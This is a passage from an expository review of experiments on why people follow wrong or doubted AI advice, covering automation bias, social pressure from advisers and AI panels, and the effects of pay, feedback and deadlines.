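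In the first study, the researchers varied the size of the maze. When participants saw only the AI's suggestion, they followed wrong suggestions more often in medium-sized mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in small ones (10 by 10). Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. A route to a wrong exit always passed through a wall, so they could find the mistake by tracing the line. The highlighting made no clear difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large ones (50 by 50), where tracing a line takes far less work than solving the maze.

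The next study replaced the highlighted route with written directions such as "left, up, right". These gave the same information, but participants had to follow them step by step while keeping their place in the maze. In medium and large mazes, people followed wrong suggestions more often with written directions than with highlighting, and the directions were no better than having no explanation. An explanation is of little use to someone with a doubt if checking it takes as much work as solving the original problem.

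In the third study, the highlighted route turned blue as soon as it passed through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion, and Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to agree with an AI when they know it is wrong. This is some evidence against acquiescence as a common cause of overreliance. But with only 15 people, the result is compatible with up to about 18 per cent of people following such a suggestion at least once. The maze also differs from the case of the favourite envelope, because the suggested exit has no remaining appeal once people see that the route goes through a wall.

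The fourth study found that larger bonuses reduced overreliance. In the fifth, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for harder mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues' results show that making suggestions easier to check reduces overreliance. But they did not ask participants whether they doubted individual suggestions, so some of the people who followed wrong suggestions in a large maze may not have doubted them.

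Many professional tasks resemble the written directions more than the blue line. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can easily inspect a spot that an AI has marked on a scan, but that checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one from scratch. If so, doctors will find it hardest to resolve their doubts in the cases where they most wanted help.

### Looking without seeing

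Even a complete check can fail to catch an error. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes experiments in which engineering students were trained to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a valve or sensor failed, an alarm came on and the student had to identify the fault and order a repair. In the first experiment, 42 students had an automated aid that diagnosed the fault, and 14 worked without one. Students could check a diagnosis by clicking on gauges, which each showed a reading for ten seconds. The researchers told students with the aid that it was reliable but imperfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

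The students checked more than 90 per cent of the readings they needed. The share was highest for simple faults (97.6 per cent), which took two readings to verify, and lowest for complex ones (91.1 per cent), for which they also had to adjust the system and see what happened. This fits the idea that people do less checking when it takes more effort, although the difference is small.

After at least 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students followed it, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly. Seven of the 18 had skipped part of the check. The other 11 had opened every gauge they needed, and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, but those who followed the aid spent no longer than when it had been right. Manzey and colleagues infer that these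 students had looked at the gauges without taking in what they showed. Someone who noticed the contradiction and explained it away would probably have slowed down.

In a second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each of 88 students had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked what the student had checked and seen. Eleven students had followed the aid.

| What the student did before following the wrong diagnosis | Students |
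|---|---|
| Skipped at least one necessary reading | 6 |
| Opened every necessary reading but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Opened every necessary reading, correctly reported the contradiction and followed anyway | 1 |

Three of the four students in the middle row said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only the student in the last row is known to have been aware of the contrary evidence and discounted it, and he could not give a clear reason. The students were questioned after the decision, so faulty memory could have put some of them in the wrong group. A student who saw the low flow, dismissed it as a glitch and accepted the diagnosis might later have remembered the flow as normal. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, who first reported this experiment in *Misuse of automation*, note that in earlier experiments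 up to half of the people who followed wrong advice had also looked at everything they needed to check it.

Students who had already seen the aid fail were less likely to follow it when it failed again (2 of 44, compared with 9 of 44 among those who had not). In the longer sessions, their trust slowly recovered as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but they still checked nearly everything.

Jovchevski and colleagues define weak automation bias as following a system without consulting contrary evidence, and strong automation bias as following it despite being aware of that evidence. The students who consulted the evidence but apparently never became aware of it fit neither definition well, and reminding them to check would not have helped.

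Strong automation bias may be more common where the evidence is less clear-cut than in the space capsule. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research by Skitka and others in which the belief that computers make better decisions than people strongly predicted compliance with wrong advice when the contradictory information was easy to see. The relationship was fairly weak in a later study, and Skitka and colleagues argue that effort and attention matter more when people have to look for the evidence. Someone who has seen contrary evidence can discount it by assuming that the computer knows better, but that assumption matters less if she never looks.

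Some cases are harder to classify. In a flight-simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 per cent of them did so, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist. The figures do not show how many pilots had noticed that their instruments contradicted the advice. In the 2003 Iraq War, crews operating the US Army's Patriot missile system fired on a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The crews had seen that some of the system's displays were wrong, but they acted on its classification of the aircraft as threats. They evidently had reason to doubt the system, but they could not tell from errors in other displays whether a particular aircraft was friendly.

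### When following a doubted answer is the better bet

A doubted answer can still be likely to be right, especially if the AI is usually right. Suppose that an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and a user doubts 60 per cent of its wrong answers and 15 per cent of its correct ones. In 10,000 answers, she doubts 600 of the 1,000 wrong answers and 1,350 of the 9,000 correct ones. Of the 1,950 answers that she doubts, 1,350 are correct, or about 69 per cent. In general,

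chance that a doubted answer is correct = a × f / [a × f + (1 − a) × h]

where a is the AI's accuracy, f is the share of correct answers she doubts and h is the share of wrong answers she doubts.

Her doubts are informative, because the answers she doubts have a 31 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with 10 per cent for all answers. But she should override a doubted answer only if her own has a better than 69 per cent chance of being right. Always following the AI would give her an overall accuracy of 90 per cent. If she instead overrides every answer she doubts, her accuracy falls to about 86 per cent if her own answers to those questions are right half the time, and rises to about 92 per cent if they are right 80 per cent of the time. Whether she should override therefore depends on how accurate she is on the questions where she has doubts. A traveller who saw a "closed Mondays" sign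 on the museum's door last year may know little about Copenhagen but has a very good reason to override on this point.

With the same ability to spot errors, the right response depends heavily on how good the AI is:

| AI's accuracy | Answers doubted per 10,000 | Doubted answers that are correct | Chance that a doubted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3,300 | 900 | 27% |
| 80% | 2,400 | 1,200 | 50% |
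| 90% | 1,950 | 1,350 | 69% |
| 95% | 1,725 | 1,425 | 83% |
| 99% | 1,545 | 1,485 | 96% |

A user who learned to override a chatbot that was right 60 per cent of the time had good reason to act on her doubts. If she keeps the same habit with a model that is right 99 per cent of the time, nearly all the answers she rejects will be correct. If she doubts 60 per cent of the model's wrong answers, she can doubt no more than about 0.6 per cent of its correct ones before a doubted answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Doubting so few correct answers may be hard, particularly if the errors that remain in better models are the most plausible ones.

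People may also be worse than the AI on the questions where they want to override it. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Their median score was 76 per cent with access to GPT-4, a model now several generations old, and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers thought physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test this. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people override an algorithm that outperforms them after seeing it make mistakes.

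Relying on AI could also make people's own answers less accurate. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists who began using AI to find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In procedures done without the AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. Something else that changed over those months may explain the drop, but if people do lose skill, their overrides would be more likely to be wrong and they would find it harder to avoid deferring to the AI.

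An average accuracy figure can also lead users to trust an answer too much. A chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time overall might be right only 60 per cent of the time about the opening hours of small museums. A user who doubts an answer about those hours should start from 60 per cent and go lower because of the doubt, so the answer is probably wrong.

The calculation so far treats all mistakes as equally bad. If they are not, and if overriding a wrong answer avoids the harm, she should override when

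chance the answer is wrong × cost of following a wrong answer > chance it is correct × cost of overriding a correct answer.

When a doubted answer has a 69 per cent chance of being correct, overriding it is the better choice if following a wrong answer would do more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. A forager whose app identifies a mushroom as edible loses a meal if she wrongly rejects the answer, but may die if she wrongly follows it. She should leave the mushroom alone even if the app is right 99 per cent of the time and her doubt is probably unfounded. The same reasoning can favour following an AI's answer that she thinks is probably wrong, such as a warning that her chest pain needs urgent attention.

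Checking a doubted answer can be better than following or overriding it. Suppose a wrong answer would waste two hours and a check would reliably prevent this. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, a doubted answer has a 31 per cent chance of being wrong, so a check is worthwhile if it takes less than about 37 minutes. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, that limit falls to under five minutes. A sensible user will therefore check fewer of her doubts as models improve, but a check that takes about a minute, such as looking up a museum's hours, would still be worthwhile.

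## Social pressure to go along with an AI

A patient who doubts her doctor's advice may agree to a treatment anyway because she worries that saying no would insult the doctor. Turning down a chatbot's advice ought to be easier, because no person is there to be insulted. Experiments with human advisers show how this kind of pressure can affect decisions, and which of its causes could also apply to software.

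### Following a person whose advice you distrust

In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported six experiments on advisers with a conflict of interest. In the first, they recruited 240 people in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a stranger, who had to choose between two die rolls, A and B, each with its own list of small prizes. In a pre-test, 98 per cent of people preferred the prizes for A. Most of the advisers, however, would get a roll of their own only if the chooser picked B. The choosers saw both lists before deciding, so they could tell that B was worse.

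When these advisers recommended B without saying they would gain from it, 53 per cent of choosers took it. When the researchers made the advisers disclose this in writing, 81 per cent did. Yet disclosure lowered trust, as choosers agreed less that the adviser had put the chooser's interests first (2.9 against 3.4 on a five-point scale). They were also less pleased with their choice, felt more pressure to help the adviser and were more uncomfortable about refusing. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, because a disclosure meant as a warning can work like a beggar's request, which is hard to refuse face to face.

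Later experiments in the series changed who disclosed the conflict of interest and whether the adviser was watching. The figures below cover choosers who were told about their adviser's conflict and whose adviser recommended the worse roll.

| Experiment | Circumstances | Took the worse roll |
|---|---|---|
| Third | Adviser disclosed the conflict | 84% |
| Third | A third party disclosed it | 52% |
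| Fourth | Adviser disclosed it | 92% |
| Fourth | A third party disclosed it, and the adviser knew | 72% |
| Fourth | A third party disclosed it, and the adviser did not know | 47% |
| Fifth | Adviser disclosed it and watched the decision | 88% |
| Fifth | The same choosers, after a chance to change their minds in private | 50% |
| Fifth | Adviser disclosed it and left before the decision | 59% |

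In the third and fourth experiments, trust was about equally low however the choosers learned of the conflict, so differences in trust can't explain why compliance varied so much. This is strong evidence that social reasons can lead people to follow advice they distrust. Even when choosers decided alone, 59 per cent took the worse roll after a disclosure, compared with 15 per cent without one. They knew the adviser would later learn their choice by receiving a voucher or not, and some may simply have wanted to do a stranger a favour.

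The same researchers later approached 253 passengers on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. A man in business dress asked them to fill in a short survey, then let them choose between $5 in cash and a lottery worth $4.72 on average. When he gave no advice, 8 per cent chose the lottery, and 20 per cent did when he recommended it. When he also said that he would get a small bonus if they picked it, 42 per cent did, although they trusted him less.

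The researchers also proposed an explanation they call insinuation anxiety. A passenger who turns down the lottery may just prefer cash, but once the adviser has mentioned his bonus, refusing could look like accusing him of bias. The evidence from the ferry is fairly thin. Ratings of this anxiety rose only from 2.6 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.07). Disclosure raised compliance among women from 15 to 47 per cent but made no clear difference among men (32 and 29 per cent), and the adviser was always a man. In three experiments with imaginary doctors, disclosure made people more anxious about refusing but no more willing to follow the advice, and in two of them it made people less willing. The researchers suspect that people underestimate how awkward a real refusal would be.

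### Whether software can apply this pressure

Most of the conditions that create this social pressure are missing when someone doubts a chatbot. If the traveller in Copenhagen skips the museum, she doesn't have to tell the chatbot, and it loses no bonus. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes should lower her trust without making her feel obliged to anyone. A chatbot that disclosed a commission on museum tickets would be a closer match, but she would be disappointing a distant company rather than a man standing next to her. Sah and colleagues tested only human advisers.

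Psychologists distinguish two reasons for going along with others. In normative conformity, a person goes along to meet others' expectations or avoid the social consequences of disagreeing, and may still think the answer is wrong. In informational conformity, the person takes others' answers as evidence of what is true, which reduces their doubt or at least gives them a reason to follow the answer despite it.

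In Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments in the 1950s, one real participant sat in a room with seven to nine actors, who all gave the same wrong answer to an easy visual question. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), participants went along on about 32 per cent of these trials, but on only about 5.5 per cent when a single actor gave the correct answer. In a 1990 variation, public conformity was 58 per cent when the participant belonged to the same group as the others and 8 per cent when the others were outsiders. If people see AI systems as outsiders, they should feel little pressure to fit in with them. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites two studies that replaced the actors with robots. Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity, but Salomons and colleagues did find it.

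*Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of normative pressure from a single AI. In four studies, 1,445 online workers classified images that people could classify perfectly without help. A substantial share still followed clearly wrong AI recommendations. An earlier version, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, reported that its 1,085 workers did so in 8.8 to 26.5 per cent of tasks. Discomfort at disagreeing with the AI accounted for part of the effect.

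Workers followed the wrong advice less often when they thought their decisions had a large effect on real life. This is hard to explain if they sincerely believed that the AI saw the images better than they did, since higher stakes would then be a reason to defer to it. They may have known the right answer but not thought it worth an argument, or they may have barely looked at the images when the task seemed unimportant. Any discomfort they felt about disagreeing may also have come from suspecting that whoever set the task wanted them to agree with the AI, rather than from the AI itself.

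*What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2020), the first version of this research, found that wrong advice attributed to an AI was strongly persuasive even compared with advice attributed to a crowd. A wish to fit in with other people therefore doesn't seem to explain why people follow an AI's wrong advice.

### Several AIs that agree

If AIs can create something like the social pressure in Asch's experiments, several AIs should create more of it than one. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 260 people in Japan make 50 predictions each with advice from one, three or five AIs. Depending on their group, participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the partner again. Each AI was right 70 per cent of the time, and participants were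 right 64 per cent of the time before seeing advice.

People followed the AIs more often when the AIs agreed with each other, but adding more AIs did not consistently make people more likely to follow them. The table shows what people with three AIs did when their own first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched to a unanimous panel | Switched to a 2–1 majority | Gave up a correct answer to a unanimous panel | Gave up a correct answer to a 2–1 majority |
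|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 68% | 35% |

As in Asch's experiments, one dissenter made a large difference, but this might happen even without social pressure. If three advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right 34.3 per cent of the time (0.7³) and all three are wrong 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³). A unanimous answer is therefore right about 93 per cent of the time (34.3 ÷ 37). A 2–1 majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, no more often than a single adviser, so people have much less reason to switch when one adviser dissents.

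The AIs in the experiment were not fully independent, because Tsuchiya and Baba had trained them all on the same cases. On the income task, people who disagreed with a unanimous panel switched to its answer 84 per cent of the time but ended up right in only 57 per cent of cases. These figures imply that the panel was right in at most about 73 per cent of those cases. Participants may have reasonably treated the panel's agreement as evidence but overestimated its strength.

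Participants reported little pressure. When they rated how much the AI had felt pushy or put pressure on them, the group averages were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and they did not rise with the number of AIs. People who felt more pressure switched more often in one of the nine groups, and people who thought the AI was more intelligent switched more often in two. About one of these 18 correlations would look significant by chance, so this is weak evidence that people conformed for either reason. Participants mentioned both reasons in their written comments. One wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", and another wrote, "I felt I had to go along".

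Tsuchiya and Baba then tested another 88 people with panels of three AIs that had photographs of faces, human names and a conversational tone. People followed these panels no more often than the plain ones.

An earlier experiment by Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about why people go along. In it, 94 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots, which agreed with each participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. The arguments were the same however many chatbots presented them. Participants with five chatbots reported more normative pressure than those with one (3.8 against 3.1 on a seven-point scale for the first topic), but did not report being more influenced by the chatbots as sources of information.

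When Song and colleagues asked directly about pressure to agree, 3 per cent of participants with one chatbot reported it, compared with 12 per cent of those with three and 20 per cent of those with five. Some felt left out, and one compared the chatbots to a high school clique. The host chatbot may have encouraged this by pointing out that the others all agreed.

When the chatbots disagreed with them, participants with three chatbots moved about half a point towards the chatbots' view on a six-point scale, while those with one moved slightly away from it. Participants with five chatbots felt more pressure than those with one, but their opinions did not shift reliably further. Song and colleagues suggest that some participants resisted because opposition from five chatbots felt like a threat to their freedom to decide.

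The kind of question probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments' results. An income prediction has a correct answer, and agreement among three AIs is some evidence of what it is. Whether self-driving cars should be allowed is partly a matter of values, and hearing the same opinion from several chatbots gives people little new evidence.

### A robot that disagreed at random

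In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated life-and-death decisions at the University of California, Merced. In the first experiment, 135 people saw eight aerial images, labelled as containing either enemies or civilians, for 0.65 seconds each. One image then reappeared without its label, and participants said whether it had shown enemies or civilians and how confident they were. A humanlike robot then agreed or disagreed at random, after which participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

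When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and their decision about the missile went against their first identification 62 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72 per cent of trials, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent when the robot disagreed.

Many of those who switched were apparently still in doubt. Their average confidence barely changed, from 49 out of 100 before the robot spoke to 48 after they had adopted its answer. Those who kept their own answers had started at 66 and dropped by about 9 points. So people tended to switch when they were less sure to begin with.

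Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but participants had little chance to discover that the advice was worthless. The robot had told them that it could process images and could be wrong, and nobody told them which answers were correct. A participant who assumed that the robot was about as good at the task as she was would think each of them equally likely to be right when they disagreed. She would then switch about half the time, mostly when she was less sure than usual, and participants did close to that.

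People who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to switch. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that participants switched at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, not just out of deference. But participants gave the ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly because they had followed it. The robot also commented on their choices. According to UC Merced's summary of the study (2024), it said things like "I hope you are right" and "Thank you for changing your mind", which could well have made refusing to switch less comfortable.

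A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than one projected on a screen, which suggests that discomfort was not the main cause. In a second experiment, the most human-looking robots had only modestly more influence than the least human-looking. Even with box-like robots, people changed their minds about two thirds of the time.

### When the embarrassment comes from people

Social pressure can also push people towards an AI they distrust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, a study of eight computer science graduate students, describes this among students who avoided asking human experts. One said of teaching assistants, "I don't want to bother them." Another knew that AI makes mistakes but could check things "privately without anyone judging me", and used it more than they probably should.

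Pressure from other people affected whom these students asked, before they had any answer to doubt. It could also affect what they do once they doubt an answer. A student who suspects that a chatbot has explained a circuit wrongly could ask a teaching assistant, but she would have to reveal what she doesn't understand. The embarrassment makes checking less appealing, much as a long maze does. Eight volunteers describing their own habits can't show how common this is, but making a chatbot more polite or less humanlike would do nothing about the embarrassment.

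### Pressure or inference

When a question had a correct answer, people in these experiments probably complied mostly because they took the AI's answer as evidence, rather than because they felt social pressure. They followed AIs more when the AIs agreed with one another and when they themselves were unsure, while human faces and a robot's physical presence made little or no difference. The main exception is Liel and Zalmanson's workers, who had little to learn from the AI when the images were easy. People may also fail to notice social pressure or prefer not to admit it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, nobody advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly. Those who agreed with the robot gave their own reasons, but people who had given in to pressure might well have said the same.

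Sah and colleagues' fifth experiment suggests a better test of social pressure than asking people about it. Some participants would give their final answer while the AI can still respond, and others after the conversation has closed, knowing that neither the AI nor anyone who knows them will see it. People who follow the AI to avoid an awkward disagreement should override it more often in private, while privacy should make no difference to those who follow it because they think it is right.

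The remedy depends on why people follow the AI. A user who finds it awkward to disagree may need only a private way to do so. That would not help someone who takes three chatbots' agreement as proof. This user needs to know whether the chatbots are likely to make the same mistake, for example because they all rely on the same outdated web page for a museum's opening hours.

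## Time pressure, rewards and feedback

People who feel free to disagree with an AI still need enough time and a reason to check whether it is wrong. Researchers have varied these conditions by setting deadlines, paying for correct answers, and telling people after each decision whether they were right. In one large experiment, pay and feedback together made people much better at rejecting wrong answers. The effects of deadlines have been less consistent and seem to depend partly on whether people see the AI's answer before forming their own.

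### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave based their idea of cognitive surrender on three experiments with short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. The correct answer is 5 cents. Many people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

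Participants had seven puzzles to solve and could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) built into the survey as much as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random. Both kinds of answer came with a short explanation and sounded equally confident.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. The others opened the chatbot for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5 per cent when it was set to answer wrongly.

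The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of on their own, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already thought of "10 cents" before reading it did not give up a better answer. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. For every 100 puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, people with access to it solved about 14 fewer than people without it. They opened it for only 53 of those puzzles, so if it did no harm on the rest, every 100 wrong answers they read led to about 27 fewer correct answers.

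The table shows how often people in all three experiments followed the chatbot after opening it. The last column gives d′, the measure of how well overrides separate wrong advice from correct advice. The d′ values are only illustrative, because they come from percentages pooled across people, who also chose which puzzles to ask about.

| Experiment and condition | Followed correct answers | Followed wrong answers | d′ |
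|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Third, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 |

In the second experiment, 228 of 485 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle. The limit lowered accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent on a puzzle that everyone had to solve without the chatbot, but it did not reliably change how selectively people followed the chatbot (p = 0.10). With the limit, d′ was slightly below zero, meaning that hurried people rejected correct answers a little more often than wrong ones. A drop of this size could easily be noise, because d′ varied from 0.2 to 0.6 among the three groups that had no time limit, pay or feedback. Some of the apparent overrides may also come from people who opened the chatbot and ran out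 of time.

The change in the third experiment is too large to dismiss in this way. Of the 450 people who took part online, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had solved it. This group overrode 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the other group, and followed more of its correct ones. Their general readiness to override, c, was only slightly different (about −0.8, compared with −1.0), so greater suspicion of the chatbot alone does not explain the result. They still followed more than half of its wrong answers.

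Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers. People who did well on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were less likely to follow them.

Shaw and Nave asked participants how confident they were in their own answers, but not whether they doubted the chatbot. In the third experiment, average confidence after each puzzle was 82 per cent with the chatbot available and 77.5 per cent without it, and it was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. If many people had followed wrong answers while doubting them, we would expect lower confidence when the chatbot was wrong. But the averages include people who never opened the chatbot and people who rejected a wrong answer and felt sure of their own, so a fair amount of doubt is still possible among those who followed wrong answers.

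### How pay and feedback might work

Neither the prospect of 20 cents nor the news that the last answer was wrong tells a participant which of the chatbot's next answers will be wrong. To get better at this, people must have thought harder about the individual puzzles. They apparently did, since pay and feedback also raised accuracy on the puzzle without the chatbot from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent. (Some may have looked up the answers, although the instructions told them not to use outside help.)

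Feedback also lets people discover that a chatbot makes mistakes. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the adviser was always wrong, so students could do well simply by distrusting it. With a chatbot that was right half the time, general distrust would have led people to reject more correct answers, but they rejected fewer of them.

Because the same people received both pay and feedback, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Looking only at the first puzzle would be one way to find out, since pay could already have an effect there but feedback could not. In other experiments that varied only pay, the effect has usually been smaller.

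### Money and "I don't know"

Someone who doubts an AI's answer but has no better one can sometimes decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still decline when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

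In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36 and 44 per cent of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined only 6 and 3 per cent. The other three experiments also varied the payments. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
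|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, with reminders of the stakes | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, with reminders of the stakes | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, AI answer always shown | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, AI answer always shown | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Financial incentives restored very few of the missing "I don't know" answers, and the confidence ratings in the third experiment suggest why. With money at stake, people's average confidence in their answers was 38 out of 100 without AI and 74 with it. A correct answer gained 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering was worthwhile for anyone who thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. Someone who was 74 per cent sure would expect to gain almost 5 cents (0.74 × 10 − 0.26 × 10). Most people with access to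 the AI therefore saw no financial reason to decline. They seem to have answered because they had too little doubt, rather than because they failed to act on it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the AI was nearly always wrong, following it cannot have been a sensible way to share the work. But participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. A chatbot would often be a better source on film trivia than a hazy memory, and the researchers found that some leading models correctly answered most of the questions they tried. The experiments show that an available answer can remove people's uncertainty when it should not, but they don't show that the participants were unreasonable.

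Money did have some effect on how people used the AI. In the fifth experiment, where people saw the AI's answer whether they wanted it or not, wrong answers fell from 92 per cent of questions to 79 per cent when money was at stake. Some people may have had doubts that they acted on only when a mistake would cost them something, or the money may have made them think harder and only then have doubts. In the third and fourth experiments, people with money at stake also asked the AI for advice less often.

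The third experiment also offers some evidence that asking people how sure they are can change what they do. Without AI or money, people declined to answer 17 per cent of its questions, compared with 32 to 44 per cent in the other four experiments. Only the third experiment asked for confidence ratings, and Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that this encouraged people to guess. This evidence is weaker than a direct test because it compares separate groups of participants.

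### When trying harder does not help

Money can also make people take more care without making better decisions. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and answered again. The AI judged half of the 24 reviews correctly. After two practice rounds, participants didn't learn whether their answers were correct. For a third of the reviews, they earned 50 cents for each correct answer. For another third, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one.

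The penalty made people spend 40 per cent longer on their first answers and 10 per cent longer considering the AI's advice, but it did not make them consistently better at taking correct advice or rejecting wrong advice. When the AI gave no explanation, they became somewhat less likely to keep a correct first answer after the AI contradicted it.

Paying people to be careful probably helps most when careful thought can reveal the mistake. People judging the hotel reviews alone are right only about 55 per cent of the time, so thinking for longer is little help. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, anyone who tries the sum can see that 10 cents is wrong. People could also solve Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes with enough effort, and larger bonuses reduced overreliance there. The film questions are closer to the hotel reviews, because nobody can work out the colour of a uniform by reasoning. In two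 of the three experiments that varied money, it did not improve the accuracy of people without AI.

### Deadlines

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to prescribe medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying written rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Half of the 316 people in the main experiment had a timer and a suggested time of 60 seconds per alien. The researchers counted following a second-best or wrong recommendation as overreliance.

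| When people saw the AI's recommendation | Overreliance without the clock | Overreliance with the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Together with the case | 41% | 59% |
| After giving their own answer | 36% | 44% |

Time pressure clearly increased overreliance when people saw the AI's recommendation together with the case. Swaroop and colleagues describe the increase as only marginal when people had to answer before seeing it. On hard cases under time pressure, the people who followed the AI most readily did better if they answered first, scoring about 70 per cent rather than 55 per cent.

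Some of this overreliance was a reasonable way to save time. A second-best medicine does treat the alien, so a participant who confirms this and moves on has checked the recommendation and skipped only the search for a better one. Among people who saw the recommendation with the case, time pressure cut the average time per alien from 76 seconds to 41, while their score fell only from 77 to 74 per cent. The score of people without AI fell from 66 to 51 per cent.

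An earlier experiment had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without time pressure, and found no reliable increase in overreliance. Once people had worked under time pressure, they kept working quickly after it was removed. Haduong and Smith saw something similar when they offered a bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. People took about 20 seconds instead of their usual 30, though their usual pace would have met most of the deadlines.

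That time limit harmed people's decisions more than the financial penalty did. It made people who saw a chatbot-written explanation with the AI's answer less likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong, and less likely to switch when the advice was correct. Together, these changes suggest that hurried people were worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Haduong and Smith conclude instead that hurried people relied more on the AI, and one participant said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." But if people had only become more willing to follow the AI, they would have accepted more correct advice as well.

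Time limits have also affected experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second limit.

The researchers looked for cases in which an expert first put an image on the correct side of 25 per cent, a threshold for a type of DNA test, but ended up on the wrong side with the AI. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments, or about 7 per cent, both with and without the time limit. The 280 include assessments in which the AI was right. Mistakes made under the time limit were larger, averaging 28 percentage points from the true value, compared with 19 without it.

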